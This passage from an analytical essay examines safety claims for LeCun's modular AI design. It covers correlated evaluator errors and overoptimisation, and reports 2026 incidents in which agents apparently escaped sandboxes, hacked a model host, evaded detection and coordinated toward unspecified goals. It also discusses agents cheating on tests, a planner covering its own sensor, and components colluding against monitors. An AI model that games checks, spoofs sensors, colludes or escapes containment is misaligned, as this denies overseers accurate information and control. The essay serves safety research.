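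Byrnes does see a benefit in separating the components. In a later exchange under the post, he pointed out that even if the world model and the critic are both unreadable numbers, engineers know which is which, where each is stored and how each learns. That makes more kinds of intervention possible. If researchers could read the trained critic well enough, they could directly compare what it favours with what the designers intended, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost.

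### What the configurator can change

Both costs are sums of smaller terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s), and TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s).

Each term is one drive, such as keeping away from people or getting a particular nut onto a particular screw. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which lets it focus the system on different subgoals at different times.

In the warehouse example, the configurator can reverse the robot's choice of route by changing one weight. With the original weights, the robot takes the detour. If the configurator multiplies the guardrail's weight by 0.01, the short route falls from 1,040 points to 40 + 10 = 50, below the detour's 55, and the robot drives past the worker even though the rule about people is exactly as the engineers wrote it. LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including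 cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He would keep adjustments to the intrinsic cost simple and allow flexible changes only to the critic.

That is not enough, because the planner's choice depends on the ratio between the weights. If the guardrail's weight stays at 1 but the weight on late pallets is multiplied by 100, the short route costs 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,000 and the detour costs 5,500, so the robot again drives past the worker. Any weight on late pallets above about 67 has this effect. To prevent it, engineers would have to cap the task weights as well, or replace the guardrail term with a veto.

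The configurator also chooses the subgoals. A user may ask for an assembled shelf, but the configurator chooses the next step, such as putting a nut on a screw, and sets up a trainable part of the cost to measure progress towards it. LeCun calls this perhaps the configurator's most important function, but says he does not know how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals and leaves the question for future work.

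If engineers trained the configurator by rewarding it for lowering the total C, it could succeed by setting every weight to zero. They would have to judge it by a separate score with fixed weights, and that score would then be the real statement of what they want. Until someone specifies how the configurator learns, people write the list of things that can matter in LeCun's design, but this learned component sets how much each one matters at any moment. The lead models in the agent products of 2026 have similar control when they divide up a job, but LeCun's design keeps the list in one place where people can read it.

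### LeCun, Bengio and the rogue agents of 2026

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the attack. It was one of several incidents that year, and two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning drew opposite conclusions.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September, Yoshua Bengio offers a set of hypotheses that trace this behavior to the way developers train models. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns they copy. Developers then train them by trial and error to complete tasks and win human raters' approval. Nobody spells out what earns approval, and a model can earn it by flattering or misleading the rater. The trained model behaves as if it had goals that no one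 wrote down. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so Bengio expects more capable models to misbehave more seriously unless developers change how they train them.

LeCun gave a different explanation three weeks later, in an interview with Fortune. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents should have been in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), but these were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable and said many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity.

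Better sandboxes would probably have stopped the agents from getting out, but a leaky sandbox does not explain why they tried. Bengio describes agents that left their containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. It is hard to see how they were asked to do the last of these. Researchers could test Bengio's account against LeCun's by putting the same models in well-built sandboxes and counting attempts to leave. If LeCun is right, the attempts should follow from the wording of the task and stop when someone rewords it.

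Even on LeCun's account, the incidents count against human-written goals. If the agents did exactly what people asked, the request left out a limit that everyone would have wanted, and the agents, though competent, did not supply it themselves. His guardrail objectives would face the same difficulty, since someone has to think of each limit beforehand. But the agents were not built to his design, so the incidents do not test whether a planner with explicit guardrails would have done better.

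LeCun repeated his general view in Seoul on 12 October. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He argued that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear overnight. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a more relaxed view of fine-tuning than in his 2024 slides.

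Bengio proposes removing the goals. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its design, *Scientist AI*, centres on a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. In LeCun's terms, the design keeps a world model but omits the actor and cost modules.

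*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio and colleagues at LawZero and elsewhere, sets out a formal argument that such a system can predict what agents will do without being one. The argument depends on two features of the training:

- The training data separates what people said from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The Predictor learns as a fact that the company made the statement, and has to weigh all the evidence to judge whether the product is safe.
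- Training does not reward the Predictor for what its answers go on to cause. It therefore has no incentive to give a false answer that would bring about some preferred result.

An agent built by someone else could then propose an action, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms before the agent acted. The Predictor would therefore serve as an evaluator in a modular system. People would still have to decide which harms count and how much risk is too much, and they would express those goals as a threshold on the Predictor's estimates.

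The same paper concedes that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". A developer could attach a planner that tries thousands of actions and keeps the one the Predictor rates best. The Predictor would remain honest, but the search would still find actions that it mistakenly rates highly, as Byrnes fears with the frozen classifier. Bengio's team intends the training to make predictions cautious where evidence is scarce, which should help because unfamiliar plans would then be rated uncertain instead of excellent. Only experiments can show whether a trained network stays cautious under such an extensive search.

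LeCun and Bengio disagree less than their public language suggests. Both think that goals that emerge from training are a poor basis for safety. LeCun would write the goals into a component that training cannot change, and he trusts engineers to write them well. Bengio doubts that any capable system trained to pursue outcomes will keep to the goals people meant, and he would prefer a component that pursues no outcome.

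### What has been built

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In an April talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", a claim that is hard to sustain given Google DeepMind's robots. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, says the company is building world models for industry. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Tech Times also reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May showed that current world models "stay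 brittle".

The clearest measured result for planning comes from his time at Meta. In June 2025, Meta's researchers released V-JEPA 2, a network trained on more than a million hours of internet video to predict abstract features of the missing parts of a scene, rather than individual pixels. They froze this network and then trained a second one, on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, to predict how the features would change after a given movement.

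A person set each task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The planner tried many sequences of movements in the world model and kept the ones whose predicted features were closest to those of the photograph. It searched again after each movement. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, robot arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A robot model trained to imitate demonstrations succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. There were few trials, and each movement took about 16 seconds to plan, which is far too slow for an aisle with people in it.

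The system had working versions of LeCun's perception, world model and actor, and a task objective, which was the distance between the predicted scene and the photograph. The team froze the perception network before training the rest, so the features used to compute that distance could not change meaning. The system had no critic. It also had no configurator, so people supplied photographs of the intermediate steps for the longer tasks. The planner had no guardrail objective to weigh against the task, so a hand in the arm's path would have affected its choice only to the extent that the hand made the predicted scene look different from the photograph.

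## Evaluators, and the sensor data they rely on

A guardrail against hitting people would have helped Meta's robot arm only if some component had detected the hand in its path. The third claim in the safety case is that another component checks every output, and that these checks ultimately rest on human goals and sensor data. This claim depends on the same kind of detection. The checks can fail if the evaluators all make the same mistake or if the sensor readings they depend on are false.

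### Where the checks end

Engineers can draw the checks as a graph, with a line from each result to whatever it relies on. For one route that the warehouse robot's planner proposes, the graph might look like this:

```
proposed route
├─ first evaluator: score from the cost function
│   ├─ written penalties and limits ........... RULE
│   └─ predicted states
│       ├─ world model, trained on old logs ... SENSOR READINGS
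│       └─ state estimate ..................... SENSOR READINGS
├─ second evaluator: a language model
│   ├─ training on people's ratings ........... HUMAN JUDGEMENT
│   └─ state estimate ......................... SENSOR READINGS
└─ supervisor's approval ...................... HUMAN JUDGEMENT
    └─ summary written by the second evaluator
```

Each branch should end in a rule that people wrote, a human judgement or a sensor reading. A branch that loops back on itself is a fault. If two evaluators each accept a plan because the other accepted it, neither check is based on anything outside the pair.

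The graph also shows that the three checks are less independent than they look. The supervisor reads a summary written by the second evaluator, which worked from the same state estimate as the first. If the perception component misses a worker, all three checks pass, regardless of the written rule. Almost every check on a physical action therefore depends on a sensor.

In the open agency model, Drexler calls for "diverse, independent" evaluators. How much safety they add depends on how independent they are, which researchers can measure.

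### How independent the evaluators are

Suppose three evaluators each miss 10% of bad plans. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of bad plans. Now suppose all three share a blind spot that covers 5% of bad plans, and each still independently misses 10% of the rest. The combined miss rate becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Adding more evaluators with the same blind spot can't bring it below 5%.

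Search makes this worse. If a planner tries 1,000 bad plans and each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. At a miss rate of 5.1%, at least one is more likely than not to pass after only 14 bad plans.

In the discussion of Drexler's essay, a commenter proposed having 10 to 20 models answer the same planning question separately, and acting only if no model's plan differs significantly from the rest. If ten models each missed 10% of bad plans independently, all ten would miss one bad plan in ten billion, but with the shared blind spot they would all miss one in twenty. The proposal also uses agreement as a sign of correctness, so a mistake that all the models share would count as confirmation.

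Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. Cross-checks may therefore become less informative as models improve.

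Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent.

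A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into an effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At the same correlation, ten models would be worth 2.21 votes and twenty would be worth 2.37, and no number of models could exceed 1/0.391 = 2.56. The commenter's second ten models would therefore add about a sixth of a vote.

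Some of the "errors" were on questions of interpretation where people also disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

Pairwise correlation does not determine how often all the evaluators fail together. Suppose there are three evaluators and four equally common kinds of bad plan. In the first case, only one evaluator misses each of the first three kinds, a different one each time, and all three miss the fourth. In the second case, all three catch the first kind, and a different pair misses each of the other kinds. In both cases, each evaluator misses half the bad plans and each pair jointly misses a quarter. But all three jointly miss a quarter of the bad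 plans in the first case and none in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and measures the joint failures directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than double the 2.3% that the models' pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on only those 17 problems, and newer models would solve more of them. Failing to solve a problem is also different from failing to notice a bad plan. Still, to learn the joint miss rate of a set of evaluators, a developer has to give them all the same known bad plans and count how many plans every evaluator misses.

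Researchers disagree about why the errors overlap. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributes most of the overlap to some cases simply being harder. A statistical model that includes only the difficulty of each case and the accuracy of each language model predicts joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the overlap, but measured it by disagreement among people, while *Smart Alone, Blind Together* inferred it from the models' own results. Both findings could be right if the cases that are hard for models are not the ones that people disagree about. In that case, a human evaluator would add more than another model would.

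How a system combines verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a system that stopped whenever any model dissented would have accepted a wrong answer at most 1.6% of the time.

The drawback of letting any evaluator stop a plan is false alarms. If 20 evaluators each wrongly object to 5% of good plans, and do so independently, 64% of good plans will draw at least one objection. People would have to settle most decisions themselves, or they would learn to ignore an objection from a single evaluator.

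Letting the evaluators confer may not help. *SLMJury* (2026) found that no debate among judges beat its strongest member working alone. Its explanation is that a confident wrong verdict can lead a judge to change a correct one. The best three-judge panel in the study beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

These calculations assume that bad plans arrive at random. A planner searching for high scores is more dangerous, because it selects for plans that the evaluator overrates. Byrnes raised this danger for a frozen cost. *Overoptimisation* means searching so hard for a high score that the score no longer reflects what it was meant to measure.

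Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used an evaluator with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) as a stand-in for human judgement, and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller evaluators to imitate its preferences. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and a small evaluator picked the one it rated highest, much as a planner picks the plan with the lowest cost.

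Let d measure how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α reflects the early gains from selection and β reflects how quickly the evaluator's mistakes overtake them. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as invented values. The best result then comes from about 1,400 candidates, and at 60,000 candidates the gold score is 7% below its peak. If β is 0.4, the best result comes from only 12 candidates. At 60,000, the chosen answers are worse than answers picked without any evaluator.

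Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results at 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to raise its score, produced a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), that also rises and then falls. Larger evaluators with more training data did better. If a score were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, picking higher scores would always help somewhat, though less than it appeared to. The fall in the gold score therefore suggests that the evaluator's errors were worse than ordinary noise. A developer without a gold score would see only the evaluator's rating going up.

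Removing the separate evaluator does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train a model directly on preferences between answers.

A panel of evaluators gives some protection. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used a small language model to write 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then used five learned evaluators to choose among them. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the test problems. The best single evaluator chose a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, and choosing by the average score of all five did so for 10%, but this difference could be due to chance. The panel did slightly but measurably better than the typical single evaluator,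 and it overrated its choices much less. More elaborate ways of weighting the five were no better than a plain average. The answers came from a very weak model, so these figures are a poor guide to how a panel would perform with a strong planner.

The same paper derives a limit on how much a search can exploit evaluators' errors. If very large errors are rare, the expected overrating of the highest-rated of K candidates, apart from any constant offset, is at most √(2v log K), where v bounds the spread of the panel's average error. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises this limit by only 41%. The limit depends on large errors staying rare throughout the search, but a planner that learns from its evaluators' responses could seek out the plans that produce them. Afrin and Shihab do not extend the guarantee to a model that keeps training against its evaluators.

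### Collusion among components

None of these failures requires intent, but a panel would also fail if a critic recognised a harmful plan and approved it anyway because both it and the planner gained from the outcome. Many safety researchers have assumed that very capable systems would cooperate in this way, which would make checks between them worthless. Drexler disputed this assumption in 2019 and again in his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, arguing that collusion depends on conditions that designers control.

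| What makes collusion easier | Drexler's countermeasure | How well it suits general models |
|---|---|---|
| Few components | Many proposers and critics | Easy to arrange, but similar models count for less than their number |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | Any one critic can expose a bad plan | Weak if people treat lone objections as false alarms |
| Similar components | Different histories and opposed objectives | Weak if one model fills several roles |
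| Free communication | Few, narrow interfaces | Software can enforce it, though ordinary text could carry hidden messages |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Fixed models that start each problem without a history | Works for short tasks, less well for projects that need memory |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Only the information each role needs | Hard, since training text describes arrangements like this one |

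The main objection is that a designer cannot count on very capable systems to work against each other when all of them would gain by cooperating. They might not even need to communicate, because if each can predict how the others reason, each can conclude that the others will stay silent and then stay silent too. People could not join such an arrangement on equal terms because they could not predict the systems equally well. Designers could in theory remove the shared gain by giving two components exactly opposite goals, but that would require far more control over what a trained system pursues than current methods provide.

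Drexler replies that he has to show only that some arrangement prevents collusion, while his critics have to show that every arrangement fails. He also argues that a capable component would infer that it faced AI critics unlike itself, any of which might expose it. These arguments answer the claim that collusion is inevitable, but they don't show that any particular system is free of it. His conditions also suit a large, varied group much better than a pair of models checking each other.

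The argument is weakest when copies of one model fill opposing roles, because two copies with the same information can make the same choice without communicating. Bengio's account of the 2026 incidents includes agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, so coordination is no longer hypothetical. But those agents did not have opposing roles, so the incidents do not test Drexler's countermeasures.

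### Two states with the same readings

Even a large panel of perfectly independent evaluators can fail if they all receive misleading sensor data. Let o(s) be the sensor readings that a state s produces, and let an evaluator compute its score E from those readings alone.

If o(s₁) = o(s₂), then E(o(s₁)) = E(o(s₂)).

The proof requires no further assumptions, because a function gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. It holds however capable the evaluator is.

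Suppose a loose strip of packing film covers the warehouse robot's laser scanner, so that the scanner reports a clear aisle whether or not a worker is in it. The robot then takes the short route in both cases. Fixing the cost function to a distance in metres prevents training from changing what the number means, but the number is still wrong if film covers the scanner.

The robot could also cause the problem itself. If the world model predicts that brushing past a hanging sheet of film will leave the scanner covered, and the cost function counts only predicted readings, then doing so avoids the 1,000-point penalty without the 15-second detour. The planner can choose this plan without any concept of deception, as long as its search includes actions that affect the sensors.

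In this example the world model contains the missing fact, since it predicted that the film would cover the scanner. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called the problem of extracting such facts *eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an automated vault that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after a sequence of actions, and people approve sequences that leave the diamond visible. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but the video it forecasts would still appear to show the diamond.

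Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider training a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the correct answers in cases they can judge. Two different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video fools people, which is when people cannot supply correct answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined many ways of favouring the translator and found a possible failure in each.

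Panels of evaluators have the same limitation. Setting aside constant offsets, Afrin and Shihab write each evaluator's score as the plan's true quality q plus an error e. Adding any amount h to q and subtracting h from every evaluator's e leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores alone therefore cannot distinguish an excellent plan from a mediocre one that every evaluator overrates by h. Asking the same question in several ways catches some shared errors, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an internally consistent error produces no contradiction to detect.

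### Software tests as sensors

For an agent that writes programs, software tests serve the same purpose as the warehouse robot's sensors. A correct program and one that merely recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers can both pass every test. Unlike the robot, coding agents often have permission to edit the files that contain the tests.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store of software builds, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team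 was using, and would have passed a check of free disk space.

The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
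| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the range across the table is far too wide to be due to chance. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal. Even at the best rate of 0.8% per run, though, an agent that did 100 similar and independent tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

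Cheating can also go well beyond the test files. InternetUA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The US standards agency NIST uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

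Counting how often agents cheat also requires an evaluator. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses software, rather than a model's judgement, to detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but not for any others.

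The agents' logs have been more reliable than their test results. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent in the collected incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is a good reason to keep logs where the agent cannot alter them. It is weaker evidence about more capable agents, and a collection of known incidents cannot include any that went undetected.

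### Independent readings and earlier approval

The most direct remedy is a second sensor that fails for different reasons. An overhead camera that the warehouse robot cannot reach would show the worker that the covered scanner misses. A state could then fool the evaluator only by producing false readings from both devices at once. A second model interpreting the same scanner data would not help. The equivalent for a coding agent is tests that it can neither read nor edit.

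Independent measurements can also reveal errors that a whole panel shares. Suppose two outside measures of quality have errors η₁ and η₂, unrelated to each other and to the panel's average error e. Subtracting each measure from the panel's score leaves e − η₁ and e − η₂, again ignoring constant offsets. The covariance of these differences (how much they vary together) equals the variance of e, with no contribution from the noise in the outside measures.

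Two such measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned evaluators from different model families that they had kept out of the panel. Their rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. For mathematics, the researchers could also use the correct answers as one of the measures. Even then, their method could not certify a useful limit on the panel's errors with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000. Independent checking is therefore most practical where a physical instrument or a known answer can show whether an evaluation is correct.

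Another remedy is to judge an action before its result comes in. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, applies this to training. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of all the rewards that follow, r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + …. If a robot turns a camera away and later receives a reward because the bay looks full, training reinforces turning the camera. MONA instead adjusts each action to increase only r_t + A_t, where A_t is an overseer's approval of that action. The overseer may think far ahead when judging the action, but later rewards do not reinforce it. Since the overseer sees no good reason to turn the camera, training does not reinforce doing so.

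The team tried this in three small, artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented this. In another, a model made decisions on loan applications and could hide information in its text for use at a later step. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera. MONA prevented the multi-step cheating in these two settings as well, without the overseer having to detect it.

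The method gives up some performance, because a policy cannot learn a good long-term strategy whose early steps the overseer does not recognise as valuable. It also does not prevent single-step tricks, such as an action that looks better to the overseer than it is, so training can still overoptimise against the overseer's evaluations. MONA changes how a policy learns, whereas LeCun's planner adds up predicted costs over many future steps each time it acts. Such a planner could still choose to cover the scanner now to lower its costs later, unless an evaluator also had to approve the first action on its own merits.

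## Whether learned components keep to their assigned jobs

The fourth claim in the safety case is that components do their assigned jobs and that people can read what passes between them. The evaluator depends on the other components doing their jobs, because it can judge the first step of a plan only if the state estimate describes the current state and the world model predicts what will follow. Programmers can check what a component they wrote does by reading its code, but a learned component does whatever its training rewarded, which can differ from its assigned job.

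### How an error signal crosses an interface

A neural network learns from an *error signal*. After each example, software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation works backwards from the final output and crosses the boundary between two components unless engineers block it there.

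Suppose engineers train the warehouse robot's perception component and planner together. The perception component has weights θ and sends a report r to the planner, which produces a result y. Training minimises

λ·E_job(r) + E_result(y),

where E_job measures how far the report is from the truth, E_result measures how badly the trip went, and λ sets the weight on truthful reports. The error signal that reaches the perception component is

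λ·(dE_job/dr)(dr/dθ) + (dE_result/dy)(dy/dr)(dr/dθ).

Only the first term depends on whether the report is true. The second favours any change in the report that leads the planner to a better result. In pure end-to-end training, λ is zero, so the component's label has no influence on what it learns.

Suppose the report gives each person's distance but has no field for what the person is doing, and that workers looking at their phones step into the aisle more often. Joint training could prevent some near misses by making the perception component report a phone user at 1.4 metres when the true distance is 1.8. The cost function penalises being within 1.5 metres of a person, so the robot keeps away. If one person in twenty is on the phone, the average distance error rises by only 2 centimetres, which a routine accuracy test could easily miss. The robot is safer, but its log records the wrong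 distance. An engineer who spots the error and corrects 1.4 to 1.8 also removes the only sign in the report that the worker was distracted.

### Implicit policies

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov (2022) expected LeCun's design to make machines much easier to interpret, because software could search a plan for catastrophic states before the machine acted on it. But this requires a clear separation between the components. He thought that training, especially end-to-end training, might lead the world model or the configurator to learn an *implicit policy*, a tendency towards certain actions stored in a component that is not supposed to choose actions.

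Suppose the wheels often slip on the short route through the warehouse. A world model trained partly on how trips turn out might start predicting a worker beside that route, because this prediction makes the planner choose the detour. The planner still searches and the cost function is unchanged, but the world model's unfounded prediction has determined the route. Software that checked the predicted states for danger would be checking events that no evidence supported.

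A reader pointed out, and Vendrov accepted, that LeCun's paper does not say he would train everything end to end. Vendrov still expected some joint training, because the cost module's error signal can flow back into the world model, and because the configurator has to learn to adjust the other components, which would be hard if each were an interchangeable black box.

Byrnes doubts that anyone knows what to write in the intrinsic cost, but he was moderately optimistic that learned components can be kept to their assigned jobs. In the discussion under Vendrov's post, he argued that designers can tailor a world model's structure and learning method quite narrowly to prediction, and the critic's to estimating value. This is plausible when E_job alone trains the world model, because training then doesn't reward a false prediction for producing a better trip. It is much less reassuring under joint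 training.

Another commenter worried that a component might become a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that runs its own search for outputs that score well on some internal measure. One reader thought this unlikely in a system that already has a planner, since a second one would barely improve training results. Another replied that any component may do its job better by optimising something. That seems right, but a search inside a component can be harmless. For example, a world model that predicts a chess player's next move may have to search for good moves. The search becomes dangerous if the error signal from the final result shapes it, because the system then contains a second planner with no evaluator.

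Some mixing of jobs is unavoidable. The robot's world model has to distinguish a person from a coat stand, but it can ignore the difference between two brands of pallet. That choice reflects what people care about, so it is unrealistic to require a world model to contain no trace of the goals.

### Whether training divides the work

The discussion under Vendrov's post contained no experiments, but researchers had already tested simpler systems. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie generated data from known rules and tested whether components trained together would each specialise in a different rule. In the simplest version, each rule turned two random numbers into y = αx₁ + βx₂, with its own α and β. Each modular system had as many components as there were rules, so this specialisation was possible.

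The team compared four designs:

- a single network;
- a modular system that learned how much weight to give each component's answer;
- a modular system that set those weights by looking only at which rule applied;
- a modular system in which the researchers assigned one component to each rule by hand.

Across about 20,000 trained models, the system with hand-assigned components performed best in most comparisons. Systems that had to learn the division of work performed only slightly better than the single network, and they did not find the clean division even though their networks could represent it. Telling the system which rule applied helped a little. As the number of rules grew from 2 to 32, the components specialised less well.

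The researchers also measured neglect with 1 − R·min p(m), where R is the number of components and p(m) is the share of the work that component m does. The measure is 0 if all components do equal work and 1 if one of them does nothing. Neglect also worsened as the number of rules increased. In one four-rule example, one component never contributed and another covered two rules.

The division that people fixed in advance also performed best, which is encouraging for human-designed structures. It worked partly because each component received an error signal only from its own rule. But the researchers knew all the rules because they had written them, and nobody has a complete list of the rules that govern a warehouse.

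A later mathematical analysis, *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), explains why the division is fragile. In the networks it covers, a component fails to specialise if it receives any information from outside its own part of the task. Limiting what each component receives, as Drexler proposes, may therefore help keep components to their roles as well as prevent collusion.

### Right answers from components that skip their jobs

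*Neural module networks* have components with names such as "find", "filter" and "count", unlike the unnamed components in the experiments by Mittal and colleagues. For each question, software arranges these components into a small program. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters them to keep only the black ones, counts the dogs before and after filtering, and compares the numbers. Reading the program appears to reveal how the system reached its answer.

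*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether components performed the tasks they were named for. People marked the correct output of every component for 536 examples in which a sentence described a pair of images. The researchers compared these marks with the components' outputs using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and wrongly selected ones. Because of the image software's limits, no system could score above 0.89.

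| Version of the system | Correct answers | Match with the component names (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter that sees image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter that sees no image features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, plus separate training for "find" and "filter" and restricted word inputs | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first version answered almost as well as a single network without named components, which scored 71.7%, but its intermediate outputs were close to meaningless. The flexible counter had access to the image and could do the finding and filtering itself, so the error signal did little to train the other components to do those jobs properly. In one example, the counter correctly reported three objects although "find" had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. The most faithful version lost 2.5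 percentage points of accuracy, and its components still matched their names only about half as well as they could have.

Restricting the word inputs dealt with another leak. A language network's representation of a word also reflects the words around it. When "find" received the word "llamas" from a sentence about llamas eating, it apparently looked for llamas that were eating, found none and returned nothing. After the researchers removed the influence of the other words, "find" located the llamas.

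Subramanian and colleagues also tested a system that answered questions about written passages. Training each component on the output it should produce cut the components' error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers, so keeping components to their jobs need not always reduce accuracy. Adding a component that could extract an answer directly raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also raised the other components' error from 6.9 to 9.5, because the system could learn to answer without the readable steps.

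Developers cannot count on performance tests to favour components that do their assigned jobs, even when the tests use unfamiliar questions. In one test with passages, a system trained on questions about maximums was tested on questions about minimums, and extra training for its components raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. With images, however, the version whose components were least faithful to their jobs tended to handle unfamiliar questions best.

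### Hidden information in a readable report

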